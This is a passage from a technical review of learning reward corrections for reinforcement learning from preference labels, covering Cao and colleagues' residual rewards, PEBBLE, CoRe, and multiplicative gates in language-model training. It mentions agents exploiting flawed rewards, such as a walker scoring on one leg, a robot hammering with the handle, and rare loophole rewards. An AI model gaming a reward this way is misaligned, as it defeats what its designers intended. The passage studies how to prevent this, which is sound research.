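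Multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so the scale b on its own can only correct a wrong sign. Its main use is to convert the proxy to the units of the labels, and some physics models with learned corrections include a scale for the same reason. Different pairs of b and g can give the same reward. For example, b = 1 with g = 0 is equivalent to b = 0.5 with g = 0.5·r₀. Penalising g but not b selects the pair with the smaller correction.

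Cao and colleagues use the conditioned form, in which the correction g takes the proxy reward r₀ as an extra input. Reversing the proxy's sign then requires only g = −2r₀, which is linear in that input. If g is limited to values between −1 and 1, it can still reverse the proxy's ranking of states when the proxy's values span less than 2, because g only has to fall by more than the proxy rises. In the image-based robot tasks, the extra input also gives the correction new information, because the proxy uses the gripper's measured position and the correction's other inputs are only camera images and the action.

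Conditioning the correction on the proxy's value helps less when the proxy gives good and bad behaviour the same value. The vacuum cleaner earns the same point for spilled dirt as for ordinary dirt, so the correction has to use the state to tell them apart.

### A sum where the task needs a product

One of the proxies in the robot experiments has a mistake of form. In the simulated task Walker-walk, a two-legged robot has to walk at 1 metre per second with its torso upright. Cao and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5 the task's source code without the official reward and asked it to write one. It returned

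r₀ = G(speed) + 0.5 · uprightness + 0.5 · G(height)

where G is a bell curve that equals 1 at the target value. The official reward is a product:

r = stand · (5 · move + 1) / 6

"Stand" combines height and uprightness, and "move" rises from 0 at rest to 1 at the target speed and stays at 1 for higher speeds. In the table, GPT-5's reward is halved so that both rewards have a maximum of 1. The sliding robot's torso is assumed to be horizontal and too low to earn any reward for height.

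| Behaviour | Proxy, halved | True reward | Additive correction | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks upright at 1 m/s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Stands still | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Lies flat and slides at 1 m/s | 0.63 | 0.13 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| Walks upright at 1.5 m/s | 0.57 | 1.00 | +0.43 | 1.76 |

A robot that stands still collects half the maximum proxy reward. A gate can repair the scores for standing and sliding, but not the score for fast walking, which needs a multiplier above 1. An additive correction can repair all four scores, but the amount it adds must depend on posture and speed together. A correction that only adds a posture term to a speed term will fail in the same way as the proxy.

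The proxy also gives little help at the start of training. Speeding up from 0 to 0.1 metres per second adds 0.083 to the true reward but only about 0.0006 to the halved proxy. Cao and colleagues report that GPT-5's rewards were the best of their proxies for manipulation, but that locomotion was learned more slowly with them than with a simple upright-torso proxy. They argue that the correction first had to cancel a reward for standing still. That can't be the whole explanation, because the upright-torso proxy also gives its maximum to a robot that stands still. GPT-5's reward also spans 2 points while the torso proxy spans 1, so the correction had more to cancel.

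### Gates in language model training

Most of the evidence on multiplicative rewards comes from language models, where designers usually write the multiplier by hand. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, describes a typical additive reward that gives points for a correct answer and for grounding it in sources, and subtracts penalties for cost and redundancy. The model earned the grounding points even when its answer was wrong.

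*StructReward* (2026) prevents this by multiplying the reward for good intermediate steps by the correctness of the final answer. A wrong answer earns at most 0.10, for correct formatting. A correct answer earns up to 0.35 with no credit for its steps and about 1.21 with full credit.

The most direct comparison of sums and products concerns answer length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the task reward R by

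S = 1 / (1 + α · length / average length)

where the average is over the model's responses to the same prompt. The training algorithm scores each response relative to the others in that group. If every response is wrong, R is 0 for all of them. An additive reward R + λS then ranks them by length alone, so the model learns to give short wrong answers. The product R·S is 0 for all of them and teaches nothing about length.

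| Training reward | MATH500 score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Length term added for correct answers, weight 0.01 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Length term added for correct answers, weight 0.2 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| Task reward multiplied by S | 88.7 | 2,405 |

On the harder AIME24 problems, the product raised the score from 41.0 to 44.0 and cut the length by about a third. The added length term had a gate that limited it to correct answers, but it still did badly on MATH500. Li and colleagues attribute this to its measure of length, which favoured shallow reasoning on easier problems, so a gate doesn't make up for a badly designed term. They also found that gates that open only at R = 1 fail when the task reward is graded, as a reward model's output usually is.

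Softer gates handle graded rewards in different ways. *CONCUR* (2026) caps an auxiliary score at the main task's score while the main score is below 0.5. An auxiliary score of 0.9 therefore counts as 0.3 when the main score is 0.3, but counts in full once the main score reaches 0.5. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies factors of the form 1 − λₖrₖ, where rₖ is the share of reasoning steps with a particular fault and λₖ is below 1, so no single fault can reduce the reward to zero.

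A floor of this kind is sensible for a gate learned from labels, because such a gate will sometimes close on good behaviour. The floor also makes such mistakes easier to undo. If a network produces the gate as m = 1 / (1 + e^−h), the slope of the corrected reward with respect to h is r₀ · m(1 − m), which is about 25 times smaller at m = 0.01 than at m = 0.5, so a gate that has closed by mistake reopens slowly. An unbounded additive correction doesn't have this problem. For most proxies, b·r₀ + g is the better starting point, with a gate reserved for conditions that the designer can state and check easily.

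### Learning how much weight the proxy deserves

The weight on the proxy can also vary from state to state. Research on shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide an agent towards a goal, offers the best evidence on when this is worthwhile. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start with a true reward r and a shaping reward f of unknown quality, and train the agent on

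r(s, a) + z(s, a) · f(s, a)

The weights z are learned by bilevel optimisation. An inner loop trains a policy on the combined reward, and an outer loop adjusts z to raise that policy's true return.

Their main test was balancing a pole on a cart, with a shaping reward of 0.1 for pushes that reduced the tilt. The weights started at 1, and their average rose to 1.5 in one version of the method and 1.8 in another. The researchers then reversed the shaping reward, so that it penalised the helpful pushes. The weights became negative, and the same two versions kept the pole up for about 180 of 200 steps, while plain addition did poorly throughout. Learning was even faster in both tests with a single weight for all states. The single weight fell behind only when the shaping reward was helpful for one direction of tilt and harmful for the other. A designer should therefore start with a constant b,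 and let it vary by state only if the pilot labels show that the proxy is good in some regions and bad in others.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, combine state-dependent weights with a learned additive term:

φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · r(s, a) + φ₃(s) · f(s, a)

Another pole-balancing task had a maximum score of 500. When the shaping reward encouraged the agent to copy a bad policy, the method that learns the shaping weights scored 475.5, while plain addition scored 9.04. When the shaping reward was helpful, the method scored 487.2, about 2% below plain addition's 498.9.

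In both studies the outer loop had access to the true reward at every step. The designer of a residual reward model has only a few labels, so it is more practical to fit the weights directly to those labels, along with g. Bilevel optimisation does have the advantage of evaluating a reward by the policy it produces, and it becomes practical when there are very few weights to choose. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects a vector of shaping parameters by the validation score of the resulting policy. A designer could choose b the same way with 100 labels, by scoring 20 episodes for each of five candidate values.

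### How large the correction may be

Cao and colleagues keep the correction g between −1 and 1 at every step and compare segments of 50 steps. The correction can therefore change a segment's total by at most 50, and the difference between two segments by at most 100. If the proxy scores the worse segment 150 points higher, the corrected reward still scores it at least 50 points higher, however many people prefer the other segment.

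More generally, if the proxy favours the wrong segment by D points over H steps, the limit c on the correction must satisfy

c > D / (2H)

For D = 150 and H = 50, c must be above 1.5. The designer can compute D / (2H) for every pilot pair that the proxy ranks wrongly and set the limit well above the largest value. But the limit can also be too large. If the proxy varies by 0.01 and the correction by 1, the correction soon outweighs the proxy, and the designer is close to learning the reward from scratch.

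Cao and colleagues normalise the proxy to keep the two terms on similar scales, but their paper describes the normalisation in two ways. The main text subtracts the proxy's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

(r₀ − μ) / (σ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The appendix only rescales, and only when the standard deviation is above 1:

r₀ / max(1, σ)

The shift makes no difference in the reported experiments, because the segments in a comparison have equal lengths and so do all episodes of a task. It would matter in a task that the agent can end early, and it would break a gated reward, because a closed gate would raise every below-average step to the average. The difference in scaling matters more. For a proxy with a standard deviation of 0.01, the main text's formula multiplies the proxy by almost 100, while the appendix's formula leaves it unchanged. The appendix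 says that normalisation left all the reported experiments unchanged, which is consistent only with the appendix's formula. Anyone reproducing the results should try that formula first.

Neither formula limits rare, extreme values. Suppose a proxy is 100 on 1% of steps, because of some loophole, and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation is about 10, so after scaling the loophole is still worth 10 points per step. A correction confined to [−1, 1] can reduce that advantage by at most 2. Reward hacking often begins like this, with a large reward that the agent seldom finds early in training. Clipping the proxy before adding the correction would remove the problem, but it would also treat all values beyond the clip as equal.

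Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use penalties instead of a hard limit. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the correction could raise the preferred trajectory's return or lower the other's. Their method penalises the squared total correction on the preferred trajectory, so the algorithm tends to lower the other's return. This suits proxies that give bad behaviour too much reward, the usual pattern in reward hacking. Because the penalty applies to the total, corrections of +5 at one step and −5 at another cancel out and incur no penalty if there is no discounting. A designer who wants small corrections at every step has to penalise each step separately.

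### What preferences leave undetermined

Even unlimited preferences may not identify a single correction. If both segments in every comparison have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both totals equally, so the predicted preferences stay the same, but the best policy may change. Suppose an agent receives a reward of -1 at each step until it finishes a task. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, so the best policy is never to finish.

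Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, suggest a partial remedy, which is to extend episodes that end early with extra steps in which nothing happens and the reward is 0. Comparisons between finished and unfinished segments then carry information about the constant. In a residual reward model, the proxy and the correction must both be 0 on these extra steps. A penalty on g also helps, unlike the tanh limit, because it keeps the proxy's constant unless the labels contradict it.

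A broader ambiguity comes from potential-based shaping, the kind of added term in the theorem of Ng and colleagues. With the discount factor included, it is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, these terms sum to Φ at a trajectory's last state minus Φ at its first. Comparing trajectories with the same first and last states therefore gives no information about Φ.

The vacuum cleaner's two corrections, which disagree only when the robot leaves spilled dirt behind, differ by exactly such a term. Let Φ be minus the number of units of spilled dirt on the floor. Dumping 9 units lowers Φ by 9, and picking them up raises it by 9.

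Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same outcome. Potential-based shaping meets that condition for finding the best policy, but their definition requires Φ to be 0 in states where the episode ends. The vacuum cleaner example breaks this rule when the robot stops with dirt on the floor. The designer can resolve the ambiguity by labelling trajectories that end differently, including some in which the robot leaves a mess.

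### When people judge by regret

The Bradley–Terry model, as used so far, assumes that people compare the total reward in two segments. Knox and colleagues argue that people are more likely to compare regret, meaning how far each segment falls short of the best possible decisions. In their example, every step has a reward of −1. Two segments of two steps each total −2, but the first follows the best route and the second moves away from the goal. The model based on total reward predicts an even split. The second segment has a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that about 98% of people will prefer the first.

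Let V*(s) be the highest return achievable from state s. In a deterministic task without discounting, the negative of a step's regret is its optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = r(s, a, s′) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

If people judge by regret but the designer fits a model that assumes they judge by total reward, the learned function approximates the optimal advantage function A* instead of the true reward r. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact A* as a reward preserves the optimal policies. A* equals r plus potential-based shaping with Φ = V*, which makes learning faster because the best action in each state has the highest immediate reward.

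For a residual reward model, the same mistake means adding an advantage-based correction to a proxy measured in ordinary reward. Even if the proxy equals the true reward exactly, the fitted correction will be

g = V*(s′) − V*(s)

In the example above, that is +1 for every step towards the goal and −1 for every step away from it. The designer has used labels to correct a perfect proxy, and the correction has reached the limit of 1 that Cao and colleagues set.

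Worse, the mixture can change the best policy if the correction is accurate in some states and zero in others. Suppose the agent can reach the goal by a short route of 8 steps or a long route of 12, and the proxy reward is −1 per step. The labels cover the fork and the long route, and the correction is 0 on the short route after the first step. The corrected rewards on the long route are advantages, and they total −4 because that route is 4 steps longer than necessary. On the short route, the first step has an advantage of 0 and the other seven have a reward of −1 each, for a total of −7. The agent therefore takes the long route, although it would have taken the short one with the uncorrected proxy.

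Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing whole trajectories. In a deterministic task, total reward and regret give the same preference if both trajectories start in the same state and end in the same state. However, a label on a whole trajectory gives less information about which steps were good or bad. Cao and colleagues use short segments, but a program produces most of their labels by comparing total true reward, so regret doesn't affect those labels. Regret does become an issue when people label the segments. In some comparisons from their test with volunteers, most labellers preferred the segment with the lower total reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

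A designer who needs short segments and expects people to judge them by regret could first convert the proxy reward into an advantage function, which can be estimated by training a policy on the proxy. A correction to that function has the same units as the labels. The agent would then choose the action with the highest corrected advantage, without summing advantages over time.

### Fine-tuning the proxy instead

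On the button-pressing task, Cao and colleagues used a reward network trained on 50 demonstrations as the proxy. Fine-tuning this network with preferences levelled off at a 20% success rate, while keeping it fixed and learning a separate correction reached 100%.

They trace the failure to the change of loss function. The network first minimised a squared error on demonstrations, then switched to cross-entropy on preferences after 400,000 steps. Its gradient immediately fell almost to zero, so the reward practically stopped changing. A separate correction uses a single loss from the start.

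The measurement shows that the network stopped learning, but not why. Under cross-entropy, the gradient should be large if the network's rankings conflict with the new labels. A gradient near zero suggests either that the network already ranked the labelled pairs correctly by a wide margin, or that its output units were saturated, meaning so close to their limits that changes in the weights had little effect. A fresh output layer or a rescaled output might fix saturation, but if the network already ranked the pairs correctly, the designer would need different comparisons.

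The result is therefore strong evidence against one way of fine-tuning, on one task. Anyone fine-tuning a proxy should record the gradient size and the ranking accuracy on new labels before and after the switch, and keep a frozen copy of the original network. If the gradient vanishes while the accuracy is still poor, the frozen copy can serve as r₀ and the same preference labels can be used to train a correction.

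## Learning the correction from preferences in robot tasks

An untrained robot does nothing worth judging, so a designer can't collect all the labels before training the policy. Cao and colleagues instead learn the correction and the policy together. The policy produces clips of behaviour and a labeller compares them. They then update the correction to fit the labels and train the policy on the corrected reward. They built this loop by modifying PEBBLE, their baseline that learns the reward from scratch.

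### PEBBLE

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, wanted to reduce the number of comparisons that a person has to make. A new policy moves at random, and two clips of a twitching robot give a person little to choose between. PEBBLE therefore starts with 10,000 steps of exploration that need no labels. During this phase the agent earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

r_explore(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

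Here s_k is the k-th closest state in the agent's stored experience, so the reward is high in states the agent has rarely visited. By the time labelling starts, the clips show a variety of movements.

PEBBLE trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of them. Reusing old steps saves time on the robot, but their stored rewards come from earlier versions of the reward model. Lee and colleagues therefore recompute every stored reward whenever the reward model changes. On a four-legged walking task with 1,400 labels, this relabelling improved the results substantially, and the exploration phase improved them further.

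With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE did as well on three locomotion tasks as SAC trained on the true reward. It also matched SAC on six manipulation tasks. When labels are plentiful, then, a proxy can improve the final result only slightly, so its advantage must come with fewer labels or earlier in training.

In most of these experiments, a script compared the clips, using the benchmark's official reward as the true reward. Scripted labels require no human labelers and let researchers measure success exactly, but they reproduce any fault in the official reward. Lee and colleagues found that an agent trained on the official walking reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. A script comparing clips by their official scores would not have ranked this walk below a two-legged one. With 200 comparisons from a human trainer, the agent learned to use both legs.

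### The training loop

Cao and colleagues skip PEBBLE's exploration phase and use the proxy reward to guide the robot from the first step. The numbers below are for the manipulation tasks.

1. At every step, the policy chooses an action. The program computes the proxy reward r₀, adds the current correction g, and stores the step in the replay buffer with both r₀ and the corrected reward.
2. Every 5,000 steps, the program draws 50 pairs of segments from the replay buffer, each 50 steps long.
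3. A labeller picks the better segment in each pair. The new labels join the old ones in a second buffer, which holds up to 10,000.
4. Three neural networks, each with three layers of 256 units, learn the correction from all the labels so far. They take the state, the action and r₀ as inputs and minimise the cross-entropy loss on the corrected reward.
5. The program recomputes g for every step in the replay buffer and adds it to the stored r₀.
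6. SAC goes on training the policy on samples from the relabelled buffer until the next batch of labels.

Suppose a stored step has a proxy reward of −0.3 and the correction was 0.1 when the robot took it, for a total of −0.2. If new labels lower the correction to −0.4, the relabelled reward is −0.7. Without step 5, SAC would keep learning from −0.2. Storing r₀ separately avoids evaluating the proxy again, which helps if the proxy is slow or needs sensor readings that the buffer doesn't keep.

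The three networks start from different random weights. The usual practice is to average their outputs, which makes the reward less dependent on any one set of starting weights. The paper's main text gives a learning rate of 0.003 for these networks, but its appendix gives 0.0003. For anyone reproducing the loop, the smaller value is safer to try first.

The standard schedule requires 5,000 labels over 500,000 steps. Each batch contains 50 pairs of 50-step segments, or 5,000 steps, which is as many as the robot takes between batches, so the labeller has to watch as much behaviour as the robot produces. The human trainers in the PEBBLE experiments gave up to 200 labels in at most an hour, and at that pace 5,000 would take up to 25 hours. Cao and colleagues used a script to label the pairs in all but one of their experiments.

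### Three sources of proxies

The researchers compared a hand-written proxy, a proxy written by GPT-5 and a proxy inferred from demonstrations.

| Source | Manipulation from states | Walking | Manipulation from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Minus the hand-to-object and object-to-goal distances | 0 with the torso upright, falling to −1 upside down | −1 outside a corridor from the hand to the object to the goal |
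| GPT-5 | Code based on the task's source file | Code based on the task's source file | Closeness to the goal and, for sweeping, to the object's starting position |
| Demonstrations | Inferred from 50 episodes | Inferred from 50 episodes | Inferred from 100 or 500 episodes |

GPT-5 wrote five versions for each task. The researchers kept the one that ran best and never revised it. To infer a reward from demonstrations, they used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. This method trains a network to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the policy's and rewards steps that look like the demonstrator's.

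The demonstration proxy used only 50 demonstration episodes, but building it took much more robot experience than that. The demonstrations came from an agent that had already learned the task from the true reward. Inferring the reward then took a million steps, twice as many as a standard manipulation run, and the researchers kept a checkpoint that succeeded in 100% of its evaluations. A designer in that position already has a policy that does the task and may not need a corrected reward. This proxy makes more sense when the demonstrations come from people, or when the designer wants to change how the robot does something it can already do.

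### Which proxy worked best

The main experiments covered eight tasks with ten random seeds each. In four tasks, a simulated arm pressed a button, swept a puck into a hole, opened a door or unlocked a door. In two more, a two-legged or four-legged robot walked. The last two repeated the button and puck tasks with camera images in place of exact positions. Cao and colleagues report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs. This is a sensible statistic for noisy training, but it hides occasional failures because the worst two or three runs out of ten have little or no effect on it.

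All three proxies beat PEBBLE on manipulation tasks learned from state observations. The GPT-5 proxy gave the highest success and fastest learning, and the hand-written distances came close. The demonstration proxy did slightly worse. Cao and colleagues explain that demonstrations cover few states, so the inferred reward keeps the policy close to the demonstrated paths and gives it little guidance elsewhere.

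The summary of these four tasks compares the methods at the first step where any method, excluding training on the true reward, reaches 100% success in eight of ten runs. At that point the fastest method has just finished learning and the others haven't, so the comparison measures learning speed and is made when the gap is near its widest.

The ranking changed for walking. Training was slower with the GPT-5 proxy, which rewarded standing still, than with the hand-written one. On the four-legged robot, the demonstration proxy reached a higher return but varied more between runs. The researchers think this robot is so sensitive to how it starts that demonstrations are sometimes misleading. PEBBLE had 1,000 labels on this robot and 500 on the two-legged one. Both are fewer than the 1,400 with which it had matched training on the true reward, so these tasks do test learning from scarce labels.

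With images, the demonstration proxy did best and came close to training on the true reward. But it had an unfair advantage because its policy started with an encoder (the part of the network that turns images into features) that had already been trained while inferring the reward. When the researchers gave every method the same encoder, both other proxies overtook the demonstration proxy, while PEBBLE still did badly. The researchers recommend the demonstration proxy when one is available, but their control experiment suggests reusing the encoder and writing a simple proxy by hand instead.

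None of the proxies was good enough by itself. On the button and door-lock tasks, training on a proxy alone reached at most 60% success, while the corrected reward reached 100%. In the image-based experiments, success stayed near 0% for two of the proxies without a correction. These two proxies depend only on the gripper's position and the initial layout, so the robot can score highly by moving through the right region without touching the object. Only the labels provided information about whether the task succeeded.

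The correction also helped two other algorithms that learn from preferences. SURF adds artificial labels for clips that nobody has compared, and Meta-Reward-Net (MRN) trains the reward on the agent's value estimates as well as the preferences. The smallest label budget in these tests was 100, for MRN on the button task.

### Results with fewer labels

Cao and colleagues cut the number of labels either by reducing each batch from 50 comparisons to 25, 10 or 5, or by keeping 50 per batch and waiting 10,000 or 20,000 steps between batches. Over 500,000 steps, the smallest batches give 500 labels and the longest wait gives 1,250.

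PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% in both of those settings. The corrected hand-written and GPT-5 proxies stayed at 85% or above in every setting, while the demonstration proxy performed poorly with small batches. PEBBLE did badly even with 1,250 labels, so the timing of labels matters as well as their number. During a 20,000-step wait, PEBBLE's policy trains on a reward learned without labels on the policy's latest behaviour. A proxy still gives useful scores during the wait if it is roughly right.

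This is good evidence that a sensible proxy helps when labels are scarce. It doesn't show how many labels the proxy saves, because the experiment has no setting in which PEBBLE matches the corrected reward by using more labels. It also doesn't show why the proxy helps. The proxy may reduce how much the reward model has to learn from labels, or it may lead the robot to the object sooner, so that the policy learns faster from any reward. Measuring how often each reward ranks new pairs correctly at each label count would separate these effects, but the paper reports this accuracy only for a negated proxy.

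### Results with wrong labels

On the button task, the researchers also tried two scripts that make errors. The stochastic script chooses between segments with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The mistaken script flips a fixed share of labels at random. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Reward | Stochastic | 10% flipped | 15% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
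| Learned from scratch | 71.8 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Corrected hand-written proxy | 98.5 | 98.8 | 46.0 |
| Corrected GPT-5 proxy | 94.9 | 91.3 | 48.7 |
| Corrected demonstration proxy | 86.6 | 46.5 | 28.8 |

The first column comes from PEBBLE after 300,000 steps and the other two from MRN after 500,000, so only comparisons within a column are fair. The stochastic script is also a mild test. If one segment's reward is 0.1 higher per step, the totals over 50 steps differ by 5, and the script gets fewer than 1% of such pairs wrong. The official reward for this task goes up to 10 per step, so most of the script's errors are on pairs that are nearly tied.

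Flipped labels do more damage because they affect easy pairs as often as hard ones. The model ranks an easy pair with confidence, so a flipped label on it produces nearly the largest gradient a single label can. If 10% of labels are flipped, the loss is lowest when the model gives the better segment of an easy pair a probability of 0.9. The predicted difference in return is then only ln 9 ≈ 2.2, however much better the segment really is.

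A designer can reduce the damage from wrong labels by accounting for them in the preference model. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which replaces the predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05. A flipped label on an easy pair then has almost no effect on training. Cao and colleagues describe only the plain loss, so with this change both their method and the baseline might withstand more errors than the table suggests.

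### Human labels and a real arm

In the one test with human labels, five volunteers compared pairs of clips of a simulated arm opening a window. Each training run used 400 comparisons, collected 20 at a time over the first 200,000 steps. The proxy was the distance between the hand and the object. Over five seeds, agents trained with the corrected reward learned faster than those trained with PEBBLE and reached a higher success rate.

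The screen showed each segment's total true reward above its clip, and the researchers asked the volunteers to avoid ties. They intended the reward only as a guide for close calls, and the volunteers sometimes chose against it. Even so, people who can see the true reward will make fewer mistakes than people who can't, and in a real application it wouldn't be available to show them. The study shows that the loop works with human labels, but it probably overstates how accurate those labels would be in practice.

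The real-robot experiments used a Franka Panda arm on three tasks: reaching a cube, pushing it to a goal, and picking it up and carrying it to a goal. Cao and colleagues trained every policy in simulation, with synthetic labels computed from the true reward, and then ran it on the arm without further training. A camera located the cube by a printed marker. A trial succeeded if the cube ended within 5 cm of the goal or, for reaching, if the hand ended within 5 cm of the cube.

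| Task | Simulated steps | PEBBLE | Corrected proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50,000 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Reach | 150,000 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push | 600,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Push | 800,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick-and-Reach | 600,000 | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Pick-and-Reach | 800,000 | 0.0% | 95.0% |

On the two easier tasks, PEBBLE nearly catches up by the last checkpoint, as one would expect if the proxy mainly saves time. On Pick-and-Reach, however, PEBBLE was still at 0% after 800,000 steps. The proxy for this task rewards the hand for approaching the cube, which is one of the two terms in the true reward, so the correction has to supply only the other term, the distance from the cube to the goal. PEBBLE has to learn both terms from labels, and a clip can't show the robot carrying the cube until the robot has learned to grasp it. One can't tell from this result whether PEBBLE would have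 needed more labels, more steps or better exploration.

The paper reports 5 seeds with 20 trials each for every entry, but 100 trials can't produce a rate of 33.3%. All the reported rates would fit 60 trials, or three seeds. With 60 trials, the last comparison on Push is 57 successes against 54, which is too close to count as a difference. The gap on Pick-and-Reach is large enough to count as one with either 60 or 100 trials.

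These trials show that policies trained on a corrected reward can work on a physical arm, but not that the method saves human effort there. No person labelled anything, and the robot's hundreds of thousands of training steps all took place in simulation.

### CoRe: a proxy that changes during training

No other group appears to have published a replication of these robot results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dispute how widely the results apply, because the method failed on their reward-hacking benchmarks. The closest independent work on robots is *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026), which also adds a learned term to a reward written in code. *CoRe* doesn't cite Cao and colleagues, and it uses neither human nor scripted labels.

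In CoRe, the language model GPT-4.1 mini writes the reward code. It gets a description of the task and the state variables, but doesn't need the simulator's source code. During training it proposes new versions in groups of four, using statistics on the current policy's performance. CoRe keeps the version that agrees with the largest share of the preference labels collected so far. Checking a version against stored labels takes almost no time, whereas testing it by training a policy would take hours. This check can also rule out rewards that lead the robot to complete the task in the wrong way. In a hammering task, for example, code chosen by task completion alone led the robot to hit the nail with the hammer's handle.

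The preference labels come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that accepts images and text. It receives three frames from each of two clips, along with images of the task's start and end. It picks the better clip or gives no preference, and it also scores the progress in each frame from 0 to 1. An image-based network learns the correction from these labels. Its loss combines the usual cross-entropy with a penalty that makes the rewards within a clip follow the frame scores. The policy trains on the sum of the proxy reward and the correction, each limited to between −0.5 and 0.5.

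Ni and colleagues call the learned part of CoRe a residual reward, but the loss as they write it trains this part to predict the labels by itself. Cao and colleagues apply the loss to the sum of the proxy and the correction, which directs the correction towards the proxy's mistakes. CoRe's learned term has to learn the easy pairs too, and nothing directs it towards the code's mistakes. CoRe is therefore closer to adding two complete rewards than to correcting one. Fitting the sum instead would be a small change to the program and worth testing.

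The combination still worked very well. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Task | First code alone | Revised code alone | Learned term alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep Into | 36.0 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 97.3 |
| Button Press | 17.3 | 59.3 | 8.7 | 100.0 |
| Dial Turn | 34.7 | 89.0 | 36.0 | 98.0 |
| Hammer | 34.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 | 98.0 |
| Peg Insert | 50.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 100.0 |
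| Average of seven tasks | 53.2 | 83.4 | 59.0 | 99.0 |

Revising the proxy's code raised the average by 30 points, and adding the learned term raised it by another 16. The average includes two easy tasks, Soccer and Drawer Open. A designer who keeps the first proxy fixed may therefore miss the gain that is easier to get, because the labels collected for the correction can also be used to choose between rewritten proxies.

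On Button Press, the learned term alone succeeded in 8.7% of trials and the coded reward alone in 59.3%, but together they succeeded in 100%. One possible reason is that the coded reward brings the hand to the button, so the clips show presses that differ in quality and the labels become informative. Another is that the two parts make different errors, since the coded reward uses positions and the learned term uses images. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. On three tasks with cloth, rope and water, the learned term did better than the coded reward, probably because the state of a crumpled cloth is hard to score in a few lines of code.

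CoRe used 500 labels on each of the rigid-object tasks, while three other methods based on image-reading models used between 4,900 and 21,000. This comparison somewhat overstates CoRe's advantage, because each of its labels involves eight images and comes with six progress scores. RL-VLM-F, which compares single images, used ten times as many labels but only 2.5 times as many images. Without the progress scores, the success of CoRe's learned term fell from 49.3% to 12.7% on Hammer and from 36% to 0% on Peg Insert.

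Ni and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and ran each one 20 times on a real UR5 arm without further training. CoRe's policies opened a drawer in 90% of trials, turned a dial in 70% and hammered a nail in 80%. The best results from any other method were 80%, 45% and 35%. In cloth folding, CoRe's average corner error was 3.2 cm, against 4.5 cm for the next best method.

### When no person supplies the labels

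A full CoRe run costs about $0.37 in fees for the two models. At that price labels are no longer scarce, so their accuracy becomes the main limit. The original reason for learning a correction was that people's time is expensive, and that reason mostly disappears.

Across the ten tasks, the model preferred the clip with more progress in 51.5% of comparisons, preferred the other clip in 15.0%, and expressed no preference in 33.5%. About 23% of the preferences it expressed were therefore wrong. Cao and colleagues' method succeeded less than half the time with only 15% of labels flipped, yet CoRe succeeded almost every time. The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. A model that reads images is most likely to be wrong when two clips look alike, and those mistakes do little harm, whereas random flips also mislabel pairs in which one clip is clearly better. The frame scores and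 the revised code also protect CoRe from errors.

More labels will average out random errors but not systematic ones. If the labelling model can't detect that a peg has missed its hole by a few millimetres, it will mislabel every similar clip, and the network will learn the mistake. A better labelling model helps somewhat. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash raised the learned term's success on Hammer from 49.3% to 62.6%, at six times the cost. Video-LLaVA-7B, a small open model, couldn't produce usable labels.

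The labels also differ in meaning, because the model is instructed to choose the clip whose final frame is closer to the finished task and to consider only progress. For training, the researchers made the robot arm invisible in the images so that the model would concentrate on the objects. Labels like these can't express a preference for slow, smooth or cautious movement. By the same rule, a clip in which the hammer's handle drives the nail in should beat one in which the head misses. The labels therefore suit a proxy that measures progress badly, but they can't repair one that leaves out how people want the robot to behave.

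CoRe also relies partly on true rewards. It selects the first version of the code by task completion before training starts, and the language model receives task scores when it revises the code. On a real robot, somebody would have to build a sensor to measure completion. A designer who uses machine labels should also have people label a sample of the same pairs, preferably a few hundred, to estimate the machine labels' error rate. With 200 pairs and an error rate near 20%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points. The sample would also show whether the errors fall on close calls or clear cases.

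### When preferences add a second goal

Sometimes the proxy is correct about the task, but people also want something else. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the baseline reward and people's preferences as separate objectives. They first train the best policy for the baseline reward, then collect comparisons of its trajectories and train a model of people's preferences. This produces a set of Pareto-optimal policies, which can't do better on one objective without doing worse on the other.

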